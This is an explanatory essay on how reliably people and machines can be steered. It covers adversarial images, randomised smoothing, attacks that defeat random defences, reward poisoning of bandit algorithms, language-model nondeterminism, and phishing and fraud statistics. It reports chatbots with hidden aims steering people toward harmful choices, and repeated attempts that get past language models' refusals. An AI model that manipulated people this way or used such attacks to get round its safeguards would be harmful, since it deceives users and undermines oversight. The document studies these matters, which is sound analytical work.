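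RaCaS used no imitation, yet it reached almost the same steering rate as the adversary that did. Errors in the imitation may therefore have lowered that adversary's rate only slightly, but the similarity could also be a coincidence, since RaCaS had weaknesses of its own. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues admit that several of its settings were arbitrary, and they regard 69.8% as a lower bound on what the method could achieve.

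### Removing the randomness

The adversary failed to steer 23.6% of the imitation's choices. Errors in the imitation can't explain these failures, because the adversary had trained on the imitation itself. The imitation turns its running summary into a probability for each square, then picks at random according to those probabilities. Researchers could measure the effect of this randomness by running the same adversary against a copy of the imitation that always picks the more probable square, keeping the reward rule and the learned habits unchanged.

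If removing the randomness raised the steering rate from 76.4% to 95%, randomness would account for about 19 of the 23.6 points missing from a perfect score. If the rate hardly rose, the limit would lie mainly in the reward rule and the imitation's habits, as it does with Beth. The researchers should also retrain the adversary against the noise-free copy, because the original learned its tactics against an opponent that sometimes acted unpredictably. A retrained adversary could hide rewards with no risk that the copy would find them by chance.

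This comparison would probably overstate the effect of randomness in people. The imitation was trained on 484 people together. If 70% of them always stayed with the target after a certain run of results and 30% always left it, the imitation might give everyone a 70% chance of staying, and so make Barton look like Ashby. It would also treat the effects of anything it didn't track, such as boredom, as chance. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi found the same problem in models of investors, where the estimates of noise included consistent behaviour that the models didn't fit.

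To measure variability in people themselves, experimenters would have to steer the same people twice. They could use a fixed schedule in two sessions a few weeks apart, changing the colours and positions to make it harder to recognise. An adaptive program would be less suitable because, if a person's early choices differed in the second session, it would treat her differently. The correlation between people's steering rates in the two sessions would show how much of the 17-point spread reflects stable differences between them.

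Experimenters could also compare the two sessions choice by choice. But once a person chooses differently, she sees different rewards, so later differences may be sensible responses to what she has learned. The best evidence would come from choices made before the sessions diverged. Each session would have few of these, so the experiment would need many people.

### Steering by conversation

A chatbot can flatter people, invent facts and answer objections, so it has many more ways to influence them than moving one-cent rewards around. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with a chatbot. Some decisions were financial, such as which product to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before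 and after the conversation.

Some people talked to a neutral chatbot that tried to help them, and others to one with a hidden aim. In emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden aim and 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. For financial decisions, the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, while its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The hidden aim therefore added between 26 and 34 percentage points, depending on which figures are used. A third chatbot, which had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, did no better than the one with only the aim.

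These effects are larger than the 20 points that the best programs gained with the two squares, but the comparison is unfair because the chatbots had no restriction like the equal-reward rule, people had no money at stake, and they could switch to any of three harmful options. More than a quarter of financial decisions also moved towards a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral chatbot. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

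Most people described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the chatbot had only an aim, and 28.9% when it also had tactics. The tactics may therefore have reduced people's trust in the chatbot without making it more successful. This could matter to a manipulator who wants to deal with the same people again.

None of this shows how dependably a chatbot could influence any one person. The design included three scenarios of each kind, but someone who resists a bad product in one conversation and accepts a different one in the next may just like the second product more. The larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues can't show this either. Even the 100 choices in the task with two squares count as one attempt at steering, because each choice affects the rewards a person finds and therefore their later choices.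 To tell whether the people who talked to the chatbots were more like Ashby's residents or Barton's, researchers would have to bring them back and try the same manipulation again after they had forgotten the first conversation.

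## Are machine classifiers more deterministic targets than people?

In the task with two squares, the best programs got people to choose the target about 70% of the time. An attacker can get the same wrong label from a frozen image classifier every time by giving it the same suitably altered photograph. But such a classifier is unusually easy to fool repeatedly. Many machines receive a slightly different input each time, add randomness or keep learning, and any of these could make an attack less dependable.

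A classifier with fixed weights repeats its mistakes because it does the same calculation each time. It combines a picture's pixel values with its weights, layer by layer, to compute a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. To make an adversarial example, an attacker works out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score of the label he wants. He then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises that score and repeats the process, usually limiting how far any pixel may move so that the picture still looks much the same. He can stop once the wrong label has the highest score, because the classifier will give that picture the same label every time it is submitted.

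### When the picture or the model changes

An attacker can count on a classifier to give the same answer only if the file and the model stay the same. If he prints the picture and photographs the print, the lighting, angle and camera change the pixel values, so the classifier receives a new input. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adversarial images can still work after being photographed, but a well-known early example, an image of a panda that a classifier labelled as a gibbon, had only a limited ability to fool the model after being rotated or resized.

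Attackers can allow for this variation by searching for an alteration that works from many viewpoints instead of one. Researchers have used this approach to make a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as a computer from various angles, and a patch that makes it output the label "toaster". These alterations are usually easier to notice. The patch, for example, looks somewhat like a toaster to people too.

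An attacker without access to the target model can design the alteration using other models and hope that it also fools the target. The researchers did this with ten networks together, and at least some of the ten got every altered picture wrong. On two other networks, the attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the kind of picture and the test.

Both networks were consistent despite these lower rates. Each picture either fools a given network every time or never does, just as each resident of Barton always gives the salesman the same answer. An attacker who can try his pictures on the target network will find out at once which ones work and can use only those.

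### Adding noise on purpose

Engineers sometimes make a classifier noisy to protect it. In randomised smoothing, the best-studied method, the program makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the program returns the most common label. Others had proposed the method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it guarantees.

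Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the ordinary classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability p, and all the remaining probability falls on one rival label. Then the majority verdict can't change as long as

size of the alteration < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If p is 0.9, no alteration smaller than 1.28σ can change the verdict, and the limit rises to 2.33σ if p is 0.99.

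To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that an attacker would most like to face among all those that give the top label with probability p. It turns out to be one that divides pictures into two groups along a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. After an alteration of size d, this classifier still gives a noisy copy the original label with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

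and this stays above one half until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can promise more protection without knowing more about the classifier.

Thurstone's model gives the same formula for a person who picks her usual option with probability p, where d is the size of a push towards the other option and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in her comparison of the two. In both cases, noise weakens the effect of small pushes, but large ones still work. The formula predicts how a push will affect the person, but for the classifier it gives only the largest effect an alteration of that size could have.

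Unlike a person who chooses once, the classifier also takes a vote. The table shows how often each would keep the original answer if p is 0.9 and the attack is as effective as the theorem allows.

| Size of push | One noisy answer | Majority of 101 noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5σ | 78% | almost 100% |
| 1σ | 61% | 99% |
| 1.28σ | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5σ | 41% | 4% |
| 2σ | 24% | almost 0% |

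A push of 1σ works on 39% of single answers but only about 1% of votes, while a push of 2σ works on nearly every vote. Voting makes the classifier more consistent, so it resists small pushes better. A customer could do the same by considering an offer on several different days and going with her most frequent answer, but if she decides on the spot, she relies on a single noisy answer.

More noise would protect against larger alterations if p stayed the same, but noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. With the noise set for alterations of size 0.5, the program labelled 67% of ordinary pictures correctly, and for 49% of all pictures it was almost certain to keep the right label under any such alteration. With the noise set for size 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. Even size 3 is modest,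 since an alteration of size 1 can change 1,000 pixels by only 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that extended the method to other kinds of noise, as well as a line of negative results about it. The guarantee also protects wrong labels as well as right ones. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack on a smoothed classifier by how much more the altered picture could change and still be certain to get the wrong label. An attacker who can alter the picture enough to win the vote may therefore produce a mistake that small further changes won't undo.

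### Does randomness itself protect a machine?

Other defences add randomness without a vote, for example by transforming the picture at random or making the network itself random. They often looked strong at first, because an attacker who measures the effect of small pixel changes gets a different result each time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, some of them random, and found that seven relied on disrupting the attacker's calculations. They got past six of these completely and one partially. Against the random defences, they averaged the measured effect over many random draws and looked for an alteration that worked on average, much as attackers do when they allow for different camera angles.

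Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, agree that defences which inject noise often seem strong because they disrupt the gradients an attacker uses. They add that the five warning signs researchers relied on to detect this don't catch every case. A defence can therefore pass the usual checks and still fail against an attack designed for it.

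Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested what randomness contributes to three defences by removing it and leaving everything else in place (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*). For randomised smoothing, they used the same noise patterns for every picture instead of drawing new ones. When the classifier took a vote over about five or more noisy copies of a picture, the fixed version resisted attack as well as the random one. They concluded that the protection comes from combining the classifier's answers for several pictures close to the original. A second defence also did nearly as well without its randomness.

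The third defence adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it. The original version got 88% of pictures right under attack. The defence got 67% right with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three patterns in a fixed rotation, it did as well as the original. Some variation therefore helped, but it did not have to be random.

Lucas and colleagues also point out that using new randomness for each submission helps an attacker who can resubmit the same picture and needs only one success. If a randomized classifier has a 99% chance of labeling the picture correctly each time, it has only a 37% chance of labeling it correctly in all of 100 submissions. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer all 100 times.

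Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat attack and defence as a game and prove that, under its rules, for any classifier without randomness, there is a random one that performs better. Under a strong attack, their random defence classified 55% of small test pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a standard method that trains the classifier on adversarial examples.

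Whether randomness helps a defender depends partly on whether the attacker can try more than once. Suppose a defender has two image classifiers, and no alteration fools both. If he always uses the first, an attacker who knows this will fool it every time. If he tosses a coin to choose a classifier each time a picture is submitted, the attacker has to guess and succeeds half the time. But an attacker who can submit the same picture five times will get at least one wrong label 97% of the time.

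Even on a single try, the advantage of randomness may be small. A defender can draw the random numbers once, keep them, and take a majority vote over the results. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough draws, this fixed classifier will very probably perform about as well under attack as the random one. This is compatible with the proof by Pinot and colleagues, because the fixed classifier may still do slightly worse.

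### Language models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the program usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. With two candidate tokens, the probability of picking the first is

F(score gap / temperature)

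where F is the logistic curve. This is the logit model again, with the temperature as the amount of noise. If the first token leads by 2, the program picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, 88% at a temperature of 1, and 98% at a temperature of 0.5. Whoever runs the model can turn this noise down, but nobody has a similar control over a customer.

A language model can produce different texts from the same question even at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the token with the highest score. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it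 as "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it may get 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions, so the model's token scores shift very slightly with how busy the server is. A shift this small changes which token the model picks only when two are almost tied, but after one different token, the rest of the text can differ too.

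This variation looks random to the person who sends the request, but it has a definite cause that she can't see, like the sleep of the resident of Ashby. When engineers at Thinking Machines changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the best consistent version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

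How much this matters to a manipulator depends on what he wants. The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. But they would agree about 98% of the time on whether to say "Queens, New York" or "New York City", both of which are true. The variation would often defeat a manipulator who needed a model to repeat a long passage exactly, but it would rarely affect one who needed a particular answer and had made it clearly more likely than the alternatives.

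### Machines that go on learning

Dezfouli and colleagues steered people by choosing which of their clicks to reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) similarly used rewards to steer bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and learn which is best from the rewards they receive. Websites use these algorithms to decide which article or advertisement to show. The simulated attacker couldn't change the algorithm itself but could change each reward before the algorithm received it.

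One of the algorithms usually picks the option with the best average so far, but occasionally picks at random to check for a better one. The attacker tried to make it choose the worse of two options. It chose that option in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it.

The attacker lowered the rewards from the other option just enough to keep its average below the target's, and left the target's rewards alone. This took little intervention because he had to act only when the algorithm picked the other option, which it soon did only when picking at random. In round t, the algorithm picked at random with probability 1/t. These probabilities add up to about ten over 10,000 rounds, and half the random picks land on the target, so the algorithm picks the other option about five times. Going on to 10 million rounds would add only three or four more picks. The total change he has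 to make to the rewards therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If he had raised the target's rewards instead, he would have had to change them in almost every round.

This attacker can influence everything except the random picks, which limit him as a customer's lapses of attention limit a salesman. But a person's lapses may continue at a steady rate, while this algorithm makes fewer random picks as it learns. Jun and colleagues also attacked an algorithm that makes no random picks and instead gives a bonus to options it has seldom tried. Under attack, it chose the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, up from 156 rounds without the attack.

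*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to every "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average reward eventually catches up with that of the best single option. Some of these algorithms choose at random throughout, but the attacker can still get the target chosen in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the average amount by which he alters the rewards per round shrinks towards zero. This works because an algorithm that reliably learns which option gives the highest reward will also learn from false rewards. Randomness doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm chooses less randomly as the target appears more rewarding.

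The gap between 9,994 out of 10,000 and the 70% for people doesn't measure how much harder people are to steer, because the two attacks had different rules. The programs that steered people had only 100 rounds and had to follow the equal-reward rule, while this attacker could lower the other option's rewards at will. Even under the same rules, though, no theorem guarantees that a person will settle on the option that has given the best rewards. She may get bored, become suspicious, or like the other square.

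### Altered pictures shown to people

The most direct comparison comes from experiments that gave people and networks the same altered pictures. Researchers used the ten networks described earlier to produce pictures for 38 people, who saw each one for about a fifteenth of a second and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does, so that the alterations were more likely to work on people.

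As a control, some of the pictures carried the same alteration upside down. This was meant to spoil a picture as much as the real alteration did without pushing towards a particular label, and it changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels given by the two unseen networks. People did worse with the real alteration than with the control in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each kind of picture. If turning the alteration upside down had made no difference, we'd expect about half.

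*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* gives the size of the effect. The real alteration raised people's error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the control, with an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations. (The numbers of participants match the earlier paper exactly, so this seems to be the same experiment and not a second confirmation.)

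The same paper reports three larger experiments, each with nearly 400 people, who could look for as long as they liked. They saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment the picture might be of an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards some other label. People's choices followed the alteration about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the faintest alteration, which moved no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255, people followed it on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the pictures followed it on 85.3%.

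Inconsistency is a poor explanation for this gap. People who aren't looking carefully choose at random, which pulls the average towards 50%, but the researchers consider this a minor factor. If attentive people followed the alteration as often as the network did, people would have to choose at random on 94% of trials for the average to fall to 52%. That can't be right, because the researchers had excluded anyone who failed some obvious questions. People mostly followed what the picture plainly showed, and the alteration influenced them only slightly. They may have resisted it because human vision learns from far richer experience and serves many purposes besides naming objects.

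Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give to a picture designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement was weak, varied widely across people and pictures, and fell nearly to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the answer choices. However, many of the pictures in those studies look strange to anyone, and guessing a machine's answer is different from being influenced by an alteration that looks like harmless speckle.

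These experiments also put the networks at a disadvantage, because the attackers designed every alteration by studying networks and then used it on people. An alteration designed by studying a human brain as closely might influence people much more strongly, but nobody can yet make one. We also can't tell from the averages whether a person who followed the alteration once would follow it again in the same picture. Finding out would take a double-pass experiment like the one with the cards.

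### Copying, resetting and asking again

Randomness doesn't cleanly separate machines from people. Some machines are random too, though an operator can often turn the randomness off, and attackers have steered random machines almost perfectly. The more important difference is what an attacker can do before the real attempt.

An attacker who has a model's weights can copy the model and practise on the copy in private. They can calculate exactly how each small change to the input affects the output, and use this to find adversarial examples. A failed attempt uses a little computing time and leaves the copy unchanged. An example that works on the copy will also work on the original if the original receives the same input and runs in the same way.

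A salesman can't do any of this with a customer. If he practises on her, she remembers his earlier attempts and may be warier next time, and if he practises on others, he learns what works on people in general. Dezfouli and colleagues partly avoided this problem with their imitation of people, which they could reset and run as often as they liked. But it imitated an average player rather than any particular person, and their adversary was less successful with real people.

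Not every machine gives an attacker this kind of access. A company can keep its model's weights secret, limit how many questions a user may ask, and replace the model every few months. The attacker may then have to develop the attack on a substitute and hope it also works on the original, which puts him closer to the salesman's position. The bandit algorithm was even less accessible, since its attacker neither copied nor reset it. He succeeded because he controlled every reward it learned from. A salesman rarely has that much control over what a customer hears about the other kettle.

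## What changes with repeated attempts, long plans and large audiences?

A salesman can call on a customer again or try her neighbours, though he can't copy her and practise on the copy. If she has a 70% chance of saying yes each time, how useful that is to him depends on what he needs. Assuming her answers are independent, three calls give him a 97.3% chance of getting at least one yes, as in Ashby, but a plan that needs ten yeses in a row has only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of working. If he pitches once to each of 1,000 people with the same 70% chance, he can expect about 700 yeses, and the actual number will rarely be far from that.

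### Chains and crowds

Long plans need very reliable steps. To have a 90% chance of completing ten steps, the salesman needs each one to work 99% of the time. But this assumes that a single refusal ruins the plan. If he can ask up to three times at each step, each step works 97.3% of the time and the whole plan works 76% of the time.

He can also try the same plan on many people. Even if it works on only 2.8% of them, 1,000 attempts will produce about 28 victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance-baiting, a fraud of this kind in which scammers build a relationship with someone over time and then draw them into a fake investment. Each worker manages dozens of conversations at once, so the fraud doesn't depend on deceiving any particular person.

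In a crowd, individual inconsistency largely averages out. If n people each independently say yes with probability p, the expected number of yeses is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). For 1,000 people at 70%, the expected number is 700 and the standard deviation is √210, or about 14.5. The salesman will get between 672 and 728 yeses about 95% of the time.

Even a very weak influence on each person can have a reliable effect on a large group. Suppose a manipulator raises each voter's chance of choosing his side from 50% to 52%. This would hardly help him with one voter, but it would win him a majority of 1,000 voters about 89% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 almost every time.

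These figures depend on people deciding independently. If the local paper prints a warning about the salesman, everybody in town may become less likely to buy from him. When any two people's answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total for n people is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they decided independently. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation for 1,000 people from 14.5 to 48. Events that change many minds at once therefore threaten a manipulator with a large audience more than individual changes of mind do.

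### When some people hardly ever say yes

Repeating a pitch helps a manipulator less if people differ in how susceptible they are. Suppose a pitch works 10% of the time on average. If everybody has the same 10% chance of saying yes each time, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so 65% of people say yes at least once.

Now suppose people's rates follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, one of a family of curves that describe how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. The average is still 10%, but half of the people have rates below about 5%, and one in ten has a rate above 27%. A person with rate p refuses k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so we need the average of this over everybody:

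share who say yes at least once = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ

The height of a Beta(a, b) curve is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying it by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the same kind of curve with b + k in place of b, and the ratio of the areas under the two curves simplifies to a product:

average of (1 − p)ᵏ = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

With a = 0.5, b = 4.5 and ten attempts, the probability that a person never says yes is 4.5/5 × 5.5/6 × … × 13.5/14, or 0.547, so only 45% of people say yes at least once.

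Each fraction in the product is the refusal rate among people who have refused every time so far. The first call succeeds with 10% of people, but the tenth succeeds with only 3.6% of those who refused the first nine. The success rate falls because the easiest customers have already said yes. Nobody has changed, although the salesman might conclude that people are growing wary of him.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts to make language models answer requests they were trained to refuse. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially. The average over all requests usually fell much more slowly, because a few requests hardly ever worked. If the chances of success follow a beta distribution, the share of failures after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion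 to k⁻ᵃ. When a is 0.5, the salesman needs four times as many calls to halve the number of people who hold out. About 20% would still refuse after 100 calls, and 10% after 400. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same slow decline for any distribution that follows a power law close to zero, so the long-run result depends on how many people are almost immune.

### Eight months of fake phishing emails

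Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations, and the records show how the same people respond to repeated attempts to fool them.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Employees received one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, and failed the test if they clicked its link. The campaigns used ten different emails, and groups of staff received them in different orders.

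| Subject of the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.82% |
| Login account | 1.85% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.62% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 8.99% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.20% |
| Document to sign | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation | 10.33% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.60% |
| Dress code | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | 30.80% |

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 9.8% at least three times, and one person had clicked every time.

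If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, and each click had been independent of the others, about 65% of employees would have clicked at least once and about 5% at least three times. In fact, fewer clicked at least once and more clicked repeatedly, as we'd expect if people differ in susceptibility. Learning from a failed test can't explain why 44% never clicked, because those people never failed one. But some of them may have learned from emails they recognised as fake, and others may seldom read their email.

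A second series, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), shows the same pattern. A company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. If every employee had been equally likely to click on each email, regardless of whether they had clicked before, about 37% would have clicked at least once.

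The experiment created some of the differences between people. A third of the employees saw no warnings on the emails and clicked on about 10% of them, while those who saw warnings clicked on between 3% and 4%. Allowing for this lowers the expected figure from 37% to about 35%, which leaves roughly three percentage points to be explained by other differences. In both organisations, differences in susceptibility reduced the effect of repetition, but much less than in the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example.

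### Does one attempt change the next?

People who click on a fake email may become more careful, or they may be forming a habit. In 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Bad Email Habits*).

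A habit could explain this gap, but so could stable differences between people. In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, people who have just said yes say yes again 25% of the time, and people who have just said no say yes 8.3% of the time, even though nobody's rate has changed. Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate the two explanations, and estimate that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The range is wide because their methods differ in how much of the gap they attribute to stable differences. Everyone who clicked also saw a page of advice about phishing, so the estimate combines the effect of clicking with the effect of the advice. Together, the two didn't make people more careful about links on average.

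Experiments that gave phishing training to only some employees found that it did little to make them warier. At UC San Diego Health, the training groups failed simulated phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, too soon for many people to have learned much. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees assigned to training clicked more often than the others, 3,593 times compared with 3,087.

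Other evidence seems to show more learning but is harder to interpret. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* reports a median click rate of 25.1% for an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% for campaigns after the tenth, but the later campaigns mostly took place in later years, when other things had changed too. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) provides better evidence that people differ than that they learn. About 70% of the employees who fell for one fake email didn't fall for another, but each person received only about ten emails, and 35.5% fell for at least one. At that rate, if everybody had faced the same independent risk and learned nothing, about 81% of those who fell for one email would not have fallen for another.

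People who resist fraud seldom credit an earlier bad experience. In a Dutch survey reported in *In their own words*, 934 people explained how they had avoided losing money in a memorable fraud attempt. Knowledge of fraud came up in 69% of the answers and an earlier bad experience in only 1.6%, though some of that knowledge may have come from experience that people didn't think to mention. According to *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, surveys suggest that past victims are more likely than other people to fall for further scams, but this could reflect lasting differences between people rather than an effect of the first scam.

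A manipulator can also make people more likely to agree to what he wants by first getting them to agree to something small, which is called the foot-in-the-door technique. *To comply or not comply* (1975) tested this with requests to take part in telephone surveys. After agreeing to answer 8 questions, 51.9% of people agreed to a second survey with 30 questions, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier request. The groups were small, with about 30 people starting in each of the two that received an earlier request. The technique relies on the idea that a freely chosen first act leads to further ones. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, studies in several areas support this idea, but others have failed to find the effect.

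When the effect does occur, long plans are more likely to succeed. If the first step of a ten-step plan works 70% of the time, and each yes raises the next step's chance to 90%, the whole plan succeeds 27% of the time (0.7 × 0.9⁹), compared with 2.8% if every step had a 70% chance.

Refusing one request can make people more or less likely to agree to the next. In the 1975 experiment, only 21.9% of people who were first asked to answer 50 questions, a deliberately excessive request, agreed to the second survey. But in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated a classic door-in-the-face experiment and confirmed that refusing an extreme request can make people more willing to grant a smaller one. The results may differ because the second survey in 1975 was for another organisation, so the smaller request didn't look like a concession.

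### Choosing the next message

A manipulator who watches how people respond can adapt his messages, but this gives him no advantage over planning ahead if he needs just one yes from a particular person and learns only whether she said yes or no. He sends a second message only if she refuses the first, and a third only if she refuses both, so he could have written the whole sequence in advance.

He gains more when a refusal tells him something about the person. Suppose half of a fraudster's targets tend to obey authority and the other half are easily tempted by curiosity. Each target falls for the right kind of message 30% of the time and for the wrong kind 2% of the time. Over ten attempts:

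- If he always appeals to authority, he catches 58% of them.
- If he alternates between the two kinds of message, he catches 85%.
- If each target's reply to the first message shows him which kind works on her, he catches 97%.

A target who explains why she doesn't believe a fraudster's story may be helping to improve the next one. In the Dutch survey, 28% of people had noticed a mistake in the fraudster's story, such as a message from a bank they didn't use. *In their own words* points out that fraudsters could correct many of these mistakes with a little effort.

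*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political persuasion on UK adults, who either talked to a language model or read a 200-word message it had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, an advantage of about three or four percentage points in each case. Responding to each person's objections may explain much of this, but people also spent longer on the subject, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

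When a target says yes, the manipulator learns which approach to use again. Hydari and colleagues coded each email for cues such as urgency, authority and financial appeal. In the model that gave their higher estimate, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points if the two shared no cues and by 11.1 points if they used identical cues.

A sender can also learn what works on a crowd without learning anything about each member. At UC San Diego Health, ten fake emails had an average click rate of about 13%, but the most effective one reached 31%. Someone who tried all ten on a few hundred people each could then send one of the best to everybody else, which would probably raise the click rate by far more than staff training could lower it. But testing an email on more people also makes it more likely that someone will report it. University employees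 reported 5.6% of the fake emails as suspicious. At that rate, if people act independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of 50 recipients will report the email.

Romance scammers keep adapting after a victim stops paying. *Love as Bait* describes scammers who confess to the fraud but claim to have fallen in love, and others who pose as people who can recover the lost money. Scammers also pass victims' details to other scammers on "sucker lists". The lists are valuable because some past victims are more likely than others to pay again. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) followed 1.33 million Americans who had paid mail scammers and found that those in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to become victims again than those in their 50s.

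### Decisions that can't be undone

Repeated attempts are most dangerous when a single yes can't be undone. Suppose a caller asks a woman every month to move her savings into his scheme, and she has an independent 10% chance of agreeing each time. If she can take the money out whenever she changes her mind, and decides afresh each month, it will be in the scheme about 10% of the time. If she can never take it out, there is a 72% chance that he will have it within a year. She is equally inconsistent in both cases, but in the second she can't reverse a yes by refusing later.

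A cooling-off period protects her by requiring her to agree twice. If her second answer is independent of her first, each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the chance over a year falls from 72% to about 11%. The rule protects a group less well if its members differ in susceptibility, because the people most likely to agree the first time are also the most likely to agree again. With the Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, 10% of people agree the first time and 25% of those agree again, so the first attempt succeeds with 2.5% of people instead of 1%. A caller who keeps up the pressure during the waiting period could weaken the protection further.

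A refusal can also be final. If each call has a 10% chance of succeeding and the homeowner blocks the caller's number after 20% of her refusals, his chance of eventually getting her savings is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%, however many times he is willing to call. If she never blocked him, his chance would approach 100% as he kept calling.
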